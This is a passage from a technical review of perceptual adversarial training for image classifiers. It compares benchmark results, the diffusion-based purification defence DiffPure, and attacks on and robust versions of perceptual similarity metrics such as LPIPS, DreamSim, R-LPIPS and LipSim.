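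On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT does better than AlexNet-bounded PAT, at 32.5% against 25.5%, but this result is harder to interpret. The training commands in *perceptual-advex* would make the AlexNet-bounded ball about half as large as the self-bounded one, which could explain the gap. But the released classifier that *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* attacked has the file name "pat_alexnet_0.5". If the 0.5 is its training limit, the two balls were about the same size and something else must explain the gap.

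### Training on stronger warps and colour changes

On CIFAR-10, PAT beat networks trained on the attack used in the test. AlexNet-bounded PAT scored 64.5% under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for StAdv training. Self-bounded PAT scored 71.0% under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for ReColorAdv training. PAT did not have this advantage on ImageNet-100, where StAdv training scored 65.3% under StAdv and self-bounded PAT scored 51.3%.

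Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that training on a wider range of image changes helps a network handle new images, even under a familiar type of attack. To test this, they repeated the StAdv and ReColorAdv training with double the usual limits but kept the test limits the same.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
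| StAdv, double limit | 83.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 76.1% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv, double limit | 92.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 81.2% | 0.0% |

*CIFAR-10 results in Laidlaw and colleagues.*

Both double-strength networks beat PAT under the attack each was trained on, and they lost little clean accuracy. A larger radius within one type of change is therefore enough to beat ordinary training on that type, without PAT's variety of changes. PAT's win over StAdv training may have come from training on larger warps or warp-like changes rather than on many kinds of change.

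Training with larger warps barely improved robustness to pixel attacks, though. Accuracy under L∞ attack rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and union accuracy stayed close to zero. PAT resists a broader range of attacks than these networks, keeping about 30% accuracy under L∞ attack while also resisting warps and recolouring.

Accuracy can fall sharply when an attack is of the type used in training but has a larger perturbation limit. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on StAdv with a limit of 0.03. Its accuracy was 54.0% at that limit but 12.6% at 0.05.

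Weak training attacks may also have made the ordinary ReColorAdv network easier to beat. When Dai and colleagues trained a network on ten-step ReColorAdv attacks, it scored 86.6% against a ten-step attack but only 39.1% against a 100-step one. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained with ten steps and tested with 100, so some of PAT's lead over ReColorAdv training could come from overfitting to a short attack. Doubling the limit might reduce this overfitting too, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a larger limit from that of a stronger training attack.

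## Tests by other groups on wider sets of attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT against five held-out attack types. Two benchmarks from 2023 tested it against more types. *MultiRobustBench* uses CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-UA uses ImageNet and its 100-class subset.

### Two rankings on CIFAR-10

*MultiRobustBench* compares 16 classifiers under 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are L1 (which limits the sum of all changes), L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, two JPEG attacks, an elastic attack and an LPIPS attack. The elastic attack warps images as StAdv does, but it blurs the pattern of pixel movements to keep the warp smooth and sets a hard limit on how far pixels can move. The LPIPS attack combines PPGD and LPA, with limits of up to 0.5 on the AlexNet distance, and a classifier must withstand both.

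A score of 30% may be good under a strong attack and poor under a weak one. The benchmark therefore uses a competitiveness ratio, which compares a classifier h with a specialist trained on the attack P:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc\*(P) is the specialist's accuracy under P, averaged over three training runs. If a classifier is right on 30% of images and the specialist on 60%, the ratio is 50. The specialists are ResNet-18 networks, so a larger network's ratio can exceed 100. One ranking uses a classifier's average ratio over all the attacks, and the other uses its lowest ratio under any single attack.

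| Ranking | Defence | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Meta noise generator, extra data | 88.9% | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 training, extra data | 91.8% | 65.44 |
| Average | Meta noise generator | 81.5% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | PAT with variation regularization | 72.5% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | PAT | 71.6% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularization | 72.1% | 2.47 |

*Top three defences in each ranking of MultiRobustBench. The PAT classifiers are AlexNet-bounded with ε = 1.*

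The meta noise generator method picks an L1, L2 or L∞ attack at random for each training image. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for clean, attacked and noisy versions of the image. The top three methods in the average ranking therefore all used only Lp attacks in training. PAT came sixth, and its regularized form came fourth or fifth.

In the worst case, every defence did worse than random guessing, which would score at least 10 because it is right 10% of the time on ten classes under any attack. PAT scored 3.04, so at least one of the 180 attacks cut its accuracy to about 3% or less. Its regularized form scored only 0.26 points higher, and three of the benchmark's six authors had developed that regularization method.

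### Why the rankings disagree

The worst-case ranking favours PAT because PAT trains on one of the nine attack types. Lp-trained classifiers had almost no accuracy under LPA in the 2021 tests, so LPIPS attacks alone would probably give most of them a worst-case score close to zero. The top three defences in this ranking also finished in the same order under LPA in earlier tests. A ranking without LPIPS attacks would be a better test of transfer. The benchmark's website lets users recompute scores for chosen attack types, but the official ranking includes all nine.

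The average ranking has the opposite bias. Three of the nine types are Lp attacks and two more are JPEG attacks, which L2 training also resists fairly well. Weak attacks count as much as strong ones, so low clean accuracy lowers a classifier's average. If an attack is so weak that its specialist still scores 90%, a classifier with 72% accuracy gets a ratio of only 80. The top two classifiers also used extra training data, and PAT did not.

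PAT's strengths are clearer in the results for single attack types. Under StAdv, which warps images, PAT had the highest average ratio of any defence, at 50.35. It didn't lead under the elastic attack, another kind of warping, where the best ratio was 38.48, from an L∞-trained classifier with a larger network and extra data.

The benchmark also has a stability constant, which measures how abruptly accuracy changes between a training attack and another attack of similar difficulty. For each such pair, the change in the classifier's accuracy is divided by the difference between the two specialists' error rates, and the constant is the largest result. Lower is better. PAT scores 5,823 and regularized PAT scores 4,947, which is 15% lower. But the constant depends on a single pair of attacks and can become huge when their difficulty is almost equal. A 58-point drop between attacks that differ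 in difficulty by 0.01 points would give 5,800.

### Network size, extra data and longer training

*MultiRobustBench* also trained its own PAT classifiers, with three runs for each setting. These used ε = 0.5, half the limit of the PAT classifiers in the rankings. Because PAT is so sensitive to ε, the findings may not hold at the larger limit.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher clean accuracy and competitiveness ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. This is surprising because larger networks often do better when the training and test attacks are the same. The researchers suggest that larger networks overfit to the training attacks. But under StAdv and ReColorAdv, larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios, so the best size may depend on which attacks matter most.

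Adding one million synthetic images from a diffusion model raised a PAT-trained ResNet-18's average score to 69.14. That is higher than the ranking's top score of 67.76, but the two are not directly comparable because these experiments used weaker Lp attacks. The worst-case score barely changed. The extra images improved worst-case ratios under Lp, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but considerably reduced them under StAdv and ReColorAdv, the two attack types against which PAT had done best in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

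During a longer training run of 200 passes through the data, the average score generally rose, but the worst-case score fell because the classifier became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. The researchers then added elastic attacks to the training and used the higher of the elastic and LPIPS losses. This made little difference to the trend, possibly because the LPIPS loss was usually higher and the elastic examples therefore rarely affected the weights.

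### The ImageNet-UA suite

Kang and colleagues released the first version of ImageNet-UA, which had six test attacks, in 2019, before PAT. In 2023 they revised it, building a larger suite around eight main attacks and including PAT in the tests. The work later appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024).

The eight attacks are:

- JPEG, which changes compression coefficients;
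- Elastic, which warps the image;
- Wood, which overlays a pattern of concentric waves;
- Glitch, which shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars;
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons;
- Pixel, which makes blocks of the image look low-resolution;
- Snow, which adds snowflakes;
- Gabor, which covers parts of the image with textured noise.

Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and uses PGD to find values that fool the classifier. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength.

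Many of these changes are easy to see, so the suite goes beyond the imperceptible ones that PAT aims to cover. People can still recognize most of the attacked images, though. In a study with four raters per image, the majority chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The share was lowest for Glitch, at 80.2%.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
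| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞ attacks | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 attacks | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

*ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-100 in Kang and colleagues.*

PAT beats L2 training by 1.2 points on UA2 and 3.4 points on clean accuracy. The paper's main text gives the best Lp score as 22.6%, which would make PAT's lead on UA2 3.6 points. Either lead is much smaller than in the original ImageNet-100 tests, where both versions of PAT had at least twice the union accuracy of L2 training, but the results are not directly comparable because UA2 is an average. The L2 training here also used a limit of about 18.8, four times the L2 test limit in the original experiments, so some of PAT's earlier lead may have come from comparison with L2 training at a smaller limit.

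Regularization raises PAT's UA2 by 3.3 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 5.6 points. When Kang and colleagues repeated the attacks on two other classifiers with different random starting points, UA2 had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. They don't report how much UA2 varies between training runs, so PAT's 1.2-point lead over L2 training could still be due to chance.

Methods other than PAT also improved on Lp training in the CIFAR-10 version of the suite, which measures robustness to attacks left out of training. The meta noise generator scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. Adding PixMix, a data augmentation method, to another form of L∞ training raised its score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

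### Purifying images instead of hardening the classifier

*MultiRobustBench* excludes defences that use randomness when they classify an image, which rules out one of PAT's main alternatives. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, a method that tries to remove an attack from the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. DiffPure first mixes the attacked image x_a with random noise z:

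$$x'=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

With α = 0.84, for example, the defense multiplies the image by about 0.92 and the noise by 0.4. A diffusion model then removes the noise to reconstruct the image. The noise masks small adversarial changes, but too much of it also destroys the object the classifier has to recognize. The diffusion model was not trained on adversarial examples, so every attack is held out.

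Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with PAT on CIFAR-10, using the PAT results from the 2021 paper:

| Defence | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for ResNet-50. The AlexNet-bounded row comes from Laidlaw and colleagues and was not part of the DiffPure comparison.*

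DiffPure's advantage under L∞ and L2 is very large. But Nie and colleagues compared it only with self-bounded PAT, and AlexNet-bounded PAT scores almost ten points higher than DiffPure under StAdv. They also left out ReColorAdv, the attack that PAT had resisted best on CIFAR-10. This omission matters because, as they acknowledge, diffusion models are sensitive to colour and DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

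The best amount of noise for DiffPure depends on the attack. In tests with a larger network, Nie and colleagues got the best results by running the noising process to 0.075 of its full length for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv. They used 0.125 in the comparison with PAT. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune this setting, and PAT has the same problem with ε. DiffPure is too slow for real-time use, while a PAT classifier labels images as fast as an ordinary classifier.

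### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

A proper attack on DiffPure needs gradients through the whole denoising process, which can take dozens of steps and a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradients by solving a second equation numerically. Errors in the numerical solution can make the gradients inaccurate and the attack weaker.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure using a shorter denoising process that removes the same total amount of noise but fits in memory, so they could compute its gradients directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of noise. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when they used the adjoint method. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test, was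 63.6% even with the better gradients, so that test also overstated DiffPure's robustness. *ADBM* (2024) likewise describes earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient and develops a stronger attack.

DiffPure's 46.8% is still well above PAT's roughly 30% under L∞, but Lee and Kim used a WideResNet-28-10 instead of a ResNet-50. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on L∞ attacks kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure no longer beats adversarial training when the defender knows the attack type. Lee and Kim did not retest DiffPure against StAdv, so its 55.0% accuracy on that attack has not had the same scrutiny.

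Combining purification with adversarial training may not help either. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure improved the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier. When Lee and Kim used their stronger attack on a similar combination, purification reduced accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and more noise reduced it to 53.0%. Both experiments used Lp-trained classifiers, so they don't show what would happen with PAT.

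DiffBreak, a 2025 attack on purification defences, makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image and uses measures such as LPIPS to keep them hard to notice. In the tests in *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced a DiffPure variant to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while TARO, a newer purification method, remained substantially more accurate. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) concludes that attacks using gradients through the full denoising process can break diffusion-based defences.

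These tests did not include PAT, and its low accuracy under LPA gives little reason to expect it to withstand a strong attack like DiffBreak. The later results remove much of DiffPure's apparent lead but are not evidence that PAT is robust to perceptual attacks.

### PAT and larger models

No one seems to have retested PAT on a wide set of attacks in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 benchmarks are still the main evidence of how it compares with other defenses. In those benchmarks, PAT did slightly better than Lp training on ImageNet-UA but worse than the best Lp-trained classifiers in the CIFAR-10 average.

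Much larger models have scored higher on ImageNet-UA without adversarial training. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, Kang and colleagues measured a UA2 of 27.7% and a clean accuracy of 86.1% for DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. An L2-trained ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 56.1%. These figures are not comparable with PAT's UA2 of 26.2%, which was measured on only 100 classes.

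DINOv2's UA2 score may also be too high. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% against ordinary PGD but 0.0% against two stronger PGD variants from AutoAttack. The same change lowered the accuracy of an L∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the ImageNet-UA attacks also use ordinary PGD, stronger optimization might reduce DINOv2's UA2 much more than an adversarially trained network's.

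Neither benchmark includes a large modern network trained with PAT. Kang and colleagues found that larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks trained without adversarial training did better on ImageNet-UA, but larger ResNets trained with PAT generally did worse on CIFAR-10. It is therefore unclear whether PAT would add much to a model like DINOv2.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that one model is unlikely to resist all current and future attack types. They cite the worst-case score of 3.30 as 3.3% robustness, but the score is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so the model's actual accuracy is lower unless the specialist scored 100%. If the specialist scored 40%, the model's accuracy would be 1.3%. The paper proposes that defences also include a way to update the classifier quickly when a new attack appears. The classifier would still need some robustness to unfamiliar attacks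 until it was updated, and PAT is one way to provide it.

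## Attacks on the similarity metric itself

PAT trains a classifier to resist altered images within a set LPIPS distance of the original, but LPIPS can be wrong in two ways. It can give a large distance to a change that people can't see, which leaves out a real threat. If the limit is 0.5, for example, invisible noise at a distance of 0.9 would be left out. LPIPS can also give a small distance to an obvious change, which lets in an image that may no longer show the same object, such as a cat repainted as a dog at a distance of 0.3.

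Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, the gradient methods that fool classifiers can also find these errors. *E-LPIPS* demonstrated both kinds of error in 2019, before PAT existed.

### Large distances for invisible changes

To find the first error, *E-LPIPS* starts from a photograph a and solves

$$\max_x\ d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a-x\|_2^2\le\tau$$

where τ is small enough that people can hardly see the change. Over 30 photographs, the attack raised the VGG-based LPIPS distance to 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the set. With SqueezeNet, a smaller network, the ratio was 1.74. These figures use the original LPIPS formula. On the scale used in PAT, which takes a square root, the ratios would be roughly 1.8 and 1.3. Either way, LPIPS rated two nearly identical pictures as less alike than two unrelated ones.

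Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested a wider range of metrics. They used 12,227 two-alternative tests from BAPPS in which all the human raters had chosen the same distorted version as closer to the original. The attacker faintly alters that version to try to make the metric rank it as further from the original than the other one. If the preferred version starts at a distance of 0.20 and the other is at 0.30, the attack succeeds once the preferred version's distance exceeds 0.30. People would presumably still make the same choice, since they can't see the change.

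The researchers ran three attacks on six metrics:

- PGD took 30 small steps and could change each colour value by up to about 4 of the 255 steps of brightness.
- A one-step gradient attack could change each value by up to about 6.
- A one-pixel attack changed a single pixel, using only the metric's output and no gradients.

| Metric | Agreement before attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one-step attack | Reversed by one-pixel attack |
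|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 87% | 31% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 27% | 67% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 64% | 82% |

*Results from Ghildyal and Liu. The last three columns give the share of initially correct rankings that each attack reversed. WaDIQaM-FR is another neural metric.*

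AlexNet-based LPIPS matched human judgments most often before the attacks. After PGD, it ranked only 20% of all the pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. DISTS was almost as accurate before the attacks and much more resistant to PGD, so a metric can match human judgments closely without being this vulnerable to PGD. However, changing one pixel reversed 67% of DISTS's correct rankings.

Some rankings were easy to reverse because the two distances were close. The average gap was 0.169 where AlexNet-based LPIPS had matched human judgments but only 0.024 where it had not, and PGD reversed 99% of the rankings in the second group.

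The attacks also worked on larger images. PGD reversed 73% of the correct rankings made by AlexNet-based LPIPS on a dataset of 256 × 256 pixel images, and 99.7% on another of 768 × 768 images. Ghildyal and Liu suggest that the 256 × 256 set was harder to attack because they had kept only pairs with a strong human preference.

These reversal rates don't measure how many invisible changes lie outside PAT's ball. The attacks start from an already distorted image, whereas PAT measures distance from the unaltered photograph. A ranking can also reverse without either distance crossing ε. Ghildyal and Liu checked visibility by measuring the pixel changes and inspecting examples themselves, and did not run a new study with human observers.

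### Errors shared between metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a defender uses, so Ghildyal and Liu tested whether attacks on one metric transfer to others. They attacked AlexNet-based LPIPS with StAdv, which warps the image, and reversed 4,658 of 11,303 correct rankings. They then measured how the 2,726 examples with the least visible changes affected other metrics.

The warped images reversed between 2% and 31% of the other metrics' correct rankings, depending on the metric. Adding 20 PGD steps raised the rates to 12% for L2, 33% for DISTS and 43% for VGG-based LPIPS. Transfer was weaker on 256 × 256 images, where PGD alone reversed at most about 11% of any other metric's correct rankings.

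Checking an image with a second metric would therefore catch many of these errors, but not all. Researchers now often report several measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine, on the grounds that individual measures can disagree and attackers can optimize against them.

### A test of DreamSim

On NIGHTS, DreamSim agrees with people much more often than LPIPS does, but it is also easy to attack. *LipSim* used PGD with an L2 limit of 1.0 to alter 500 ImageNet photographs, aiming to push each photograph's activations as far as possible from their original values. The DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy averaged about 0.6, a distance that the paper also finds between pictures with clearly different content.

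Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph with colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.0 changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. Participants in the Mechanical Turk study rarely noticed L2 changes even at a limit of 2.4. That study used different attacks, but most people would probably miss a change of 1.0 too.

The researchers also attacked the two-alternative choices in NIGHTS. They changed only the reference picture and left the two alternatives alone.

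| Metric | No attack | L2 limit 0.5 | L2 limit 1.0 | L2 limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |

*Agreement with human choices in LipSim. DreamSim combines fine-tuned versions of the other three networks.*

DreamSim had the highest agreement with human judgement before the attack, but at an attack limit of 1.0 it did worse than OpenCLIP or DINO alone, so combining several networks didn't make the metric robust. If PAT used DreamSim instead of LPIPS, the ball of allowed changes could match human judgement better on average and still exclude many changes that people can't see.

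### Small distances for visible changes

The other attack in *E-LPIPS* looks for visible changes that LPIPS scores as small. It starts with a photograph a and moves it towards an unrelated photograph b while keeping the LPIPS distance from a small:

$$\min_x\ \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\tau$$

Here τ is the LPIPS distance between a and a slightly noisy copy of a. On average over 30 photographs, the attacked image was about 16 times as far from a in L2 distance as the noisy copy (16.2 for VGG, 15.2 for SqueezeNet). A large L2 distance doesn't prove that a change is visible, but the paper describes some of the resulting images as "wildly different" from the originals.

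Such images can exist because LPIPS is much more sensitive to some changes than to others. Close to a photograph, the eigenvalues of the squared distance show how stretched the LPIPS ball is. *E-LPIPS* puts the largest eigenvalue at about 112 million times the smallest for 64 × 64 images. The distance itself scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so a small step in the most sensitive direction changes it about 10,600 times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one.

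Part of the unevenness comes from max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The smaller activations can change without affecting later layers, as long as none becomes the largest. People are also insensitive to many changes, so low sensitivity is a mistake only when people can see what LPIPS misses, as in the attacked photographs.

Ghildyal and Liu found a related weakness in AlexNet-based LPIPS. They reversed their attack by making faint changes to the version that everyone had judged less similar to the original. In 59.9% of the tests that LPIPS had originally got right, these changes lowered that version's LPIPS distance enough to rank it as the closer one, even though its visible distortion remained.

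All these experiments used LPIPS with learned weights, while PAT sets the weights to 1. The best evidence about PAT's own version is the Mechanical Turk study, in which participants noticed some of the changes LPA made within the distance bound, though people can notice a change and still see the same object.

### How the first error affects PAT

If LPIPS gives an invisible change a distance far above ε, PAT is unlikely to train on it, so a low loss within ε is no evidence that the classifier can handle that change. The classifier may still handle it, since classifiers trained with PAT resist many warps beyond ε.

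Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing this directly in *R-LPIPS*. They refitted the LPIPS channel weights on attacked images to make the metric more robust, then ran PPGD and LPA attacks bounded by the new metric against PAT classifiers for CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | PPGD, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
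| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

*Accuracy under attack in Ghazanfari and colleagues, with a limit of 0.5 on each metric.*

The drop under PPGD is large, but the first error may not have caused it. In another experiment by Ghazanfari and colleagues, R-LPIPS gave much smaller distances than LPIPS, so the same limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes. They judged from examples that the changes were invisible and did not test this on people. A fair comparison would set the two limits so that people notice the changes equally often.

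The other experiment has a similar problem, since many of its changes may have been visible. It used an L∞ limit of 0.05 and pushed the LPIPS distance of nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image above 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that limit is almost 13/255, and participants in the Mechanical Turk study often noticed L∞ changes even at 8/255.

Voráček and Hein's classifier was certified to be robust inside an LPIPS ball, but L∞ attacks still defeated it, which shows more clearly what can happen outside the ball. However, this classifier was not trained with PAT, and nobody checked whether people could see the changes those attacks made. The first error is therefore well established, but the claim that it causes PAT classifiers to fail on invisible changes is still partly an inference.

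### Images whose true class has changed

The second error could instead make training labels wrong, because PAT gives every image in the ball the label of the original photograph. If the ball around a picture of a cat includes an image that people would call a dog, PAT trains the classifier to label that image a cat.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such cases invariance adversarial examples. Let O(x) be the label people would give to an image. For a correctly classified image x, an altered image x̂ is an invariance adversarial example if

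$$f(\hat x)=f(x),\qquad O(\hat x)\ne O(x),\qquad d(\hat x,x)\le\varepsilon$$

and people still recognize x̂ as belonging to one of the classes. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't. Here it fails to change its answer when it should.

An imperfect metric can make it impossible to choose an ε that includes altered images that still show the original object and excludes those that don't. Suppose a recoloured picture of a cat is at a distance of 0.6 from the original, and an altered picture that now shows a dog is at 0.4. Any ε large enough to include the recoloured cat also includes the dog.

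Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

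The proof covers any distance, including LPIPS, but alignment is a stronger condition than PAT needs. PAT only needs a ball around each photograph that contains the invisible changes and no changes of class. Two photographs of different cats can be far apart. The result therefore doesn't rule out a metric that is good enough for PAT.

#### What happened with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues studied the problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their automated attack searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

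With an L∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The researchers also tested a classifier proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change within this limit, provided the original labels still applied. On the automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

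Adversarial training made this problem worse. When people gave a new label to automatically generated examples at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with that label 33% of the time, and one trained on L∞ attacks never did. A network trained at a smaller limit of 0.2 was still more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended one.

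#### Whether the same thing happens in PAT

Experiments show that a small LPIPS ball can contain images that look very different from the original. Separate experiments show that training on Lp balls that contain class-changing images can teach a classifier to ignore those changes. None of these papers shows that PAT's ball contains such images or that a PAT classifier gives them the original label.

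There is still reason to expect the problem, because Fast-LPA searches for images with high training loss. If an altered cat really looks like a dog and the classifier labels it a dog, the loss is high because the training label is still "cat". Fast-LPA would favour such an image if it could reach it, and the weight update would then penalize the classifier for a correct answer.

The harm is probably limited for now because PAT classifiers are still far from ignoring every change in the ball, as their low accuracy under LPA shows. Tramèr and colleagues similarly expected the trade-off to become visible on ImageNet only once researchers could train much more robust classifiers. If so, the second error would matter more as PAT improved.

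Researchers could test this by adapting the attack that moves one photograph towards another. They would choose a target from a different class, keep the AlexNet distance within PAT's limit, and ask people to name the object in the resulting image. If people named the new class and the PAT classifier still predicted the original one, the result would demonstrate the missing step.

### Average agreement and worst-case errors

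A defender of PAT could reply that training can help even if the metric is imperfect. LPIPS has a correlation of 0.94 with the average visibility of attacks, and an LPIPS ball can provide more varied training examples than an Lp ball despite the metric's errors. The results on held-out attacks support this. Laidlaw and colleagues set the limits of those attacks without LPIPS, so errors in the metric can't make the attacks artificially weak.

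A metric with a high average correlation can still make large errors, and an attacker can search for them. In tests by Ghildyal and Liu, L2 still ranked 61% of all the pairs correctly after a PGD attack, about three times the share for AlexNet-based LPIPS, even though LPIPS is the better metric on average.

The correlation study included images from PPGD and LPA, but those attacks are designed to fool a classifier, not to maximize the disagreement between LPIPS and human judgment. The study could therefore easily have missed LPIPS's largest errors.

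PAT's own training can also exploit the metric's errors. Fast-LPA's distance penalty favours changes that barely affect the LPIPS distance, and some of those may be obvious to people. An attacker at test time has even more freedom, because an invisible change outside the LPIPS ball works just as well as one inside it, and the attacker can find one without knowing anything about LPIPS. The defender's reply is therefore a good argument for using LPIPS to generate training examples, but not for treating robustness inside the ball as a guarantee against invisible changes.

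## Similarity metrics built to resist attack

Faint pixel changes can distort LPIPS distances, so several groups have tried to build similarity metrics that withstand such changes. R-LPIPS refits the weights on AlexNet's channels, LipSim trains a new network with a limit on how fast its output can change, and R-CLIP fine-tunes a large existing network. All three resist attack better than the metrics they start from, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of them improves PAT.

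### R-LPIPS

Ghazanfari and colleagues left AlexNet unchanged and refitted the channel weights w, together with the small network g that predicts a human choice from two distances. As in the original LPIPS, the training data were two-alternative judgements from BAPPS. The difference is that an attack alters one of the two distorted patches before each update:

$$\min_{g,w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L_{ce}\big[g\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\big]$$

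Here x is the original patch, x₀ and x₁ are its distorted versions, and h records the human judgement. Because training doesn't change AlexNet, noise disturbs its activations as much as before. Training can only reduce the weight of the channels that noise disturbs most.

| Metric | No attack | Attack on one version | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% | 62.5% |

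*Agreement with human choices on BAPPS, averaged over the six categories in Ghazanfari and colleagues. The attacks are PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255.*

R-LPIPS gains only two to four points under attack. Without an attack, its agreement barely changes on average, but it falls from 74.6% to 70.9% on traditional distortions such as blur and noise. R-LPIPS also has no robustness guarantee, so a stronger attack could undo the gain.

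### LipSim and its certificate

LipSim limits how much any small change can affect the metric. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing an image by some L2 distance never changes the output by more than that distance:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

In an ordinary network, a tiny change to the input can grow from layer to layer. LipSim uses layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either.

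Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings, the lists of numbers that DreamSim computes for each image, on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. It also learns to give colour-altered copies similar embeddings, which makes it rely less on colour. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tune the network on human choices from NIGHTS about which of two images is more like a reference image. They use a loss that favours a wide gap between the two images' distances from the reference, because a wide gap is harder for an attacker to reverse.

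LipSim scales every embedding to length 1 and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Suppose a two-alternative test has a reference image x, and the closer and further alternatives have embeddings a and b. The gap between the two distances is

$$M=\big(1-f(x)^\top b\big)-\big(1-f(x)^\top a\big)=f(x)^\top(a-b)$$

If an attacker changes x by δ, f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖. The gap can therefore shrink by at most ‖δ‖ times the length of a − b, so no change smaller than

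$$R=\frac{M}{\|a-b\|_2}$$

can reverse the ranking. This radius is the certificate.

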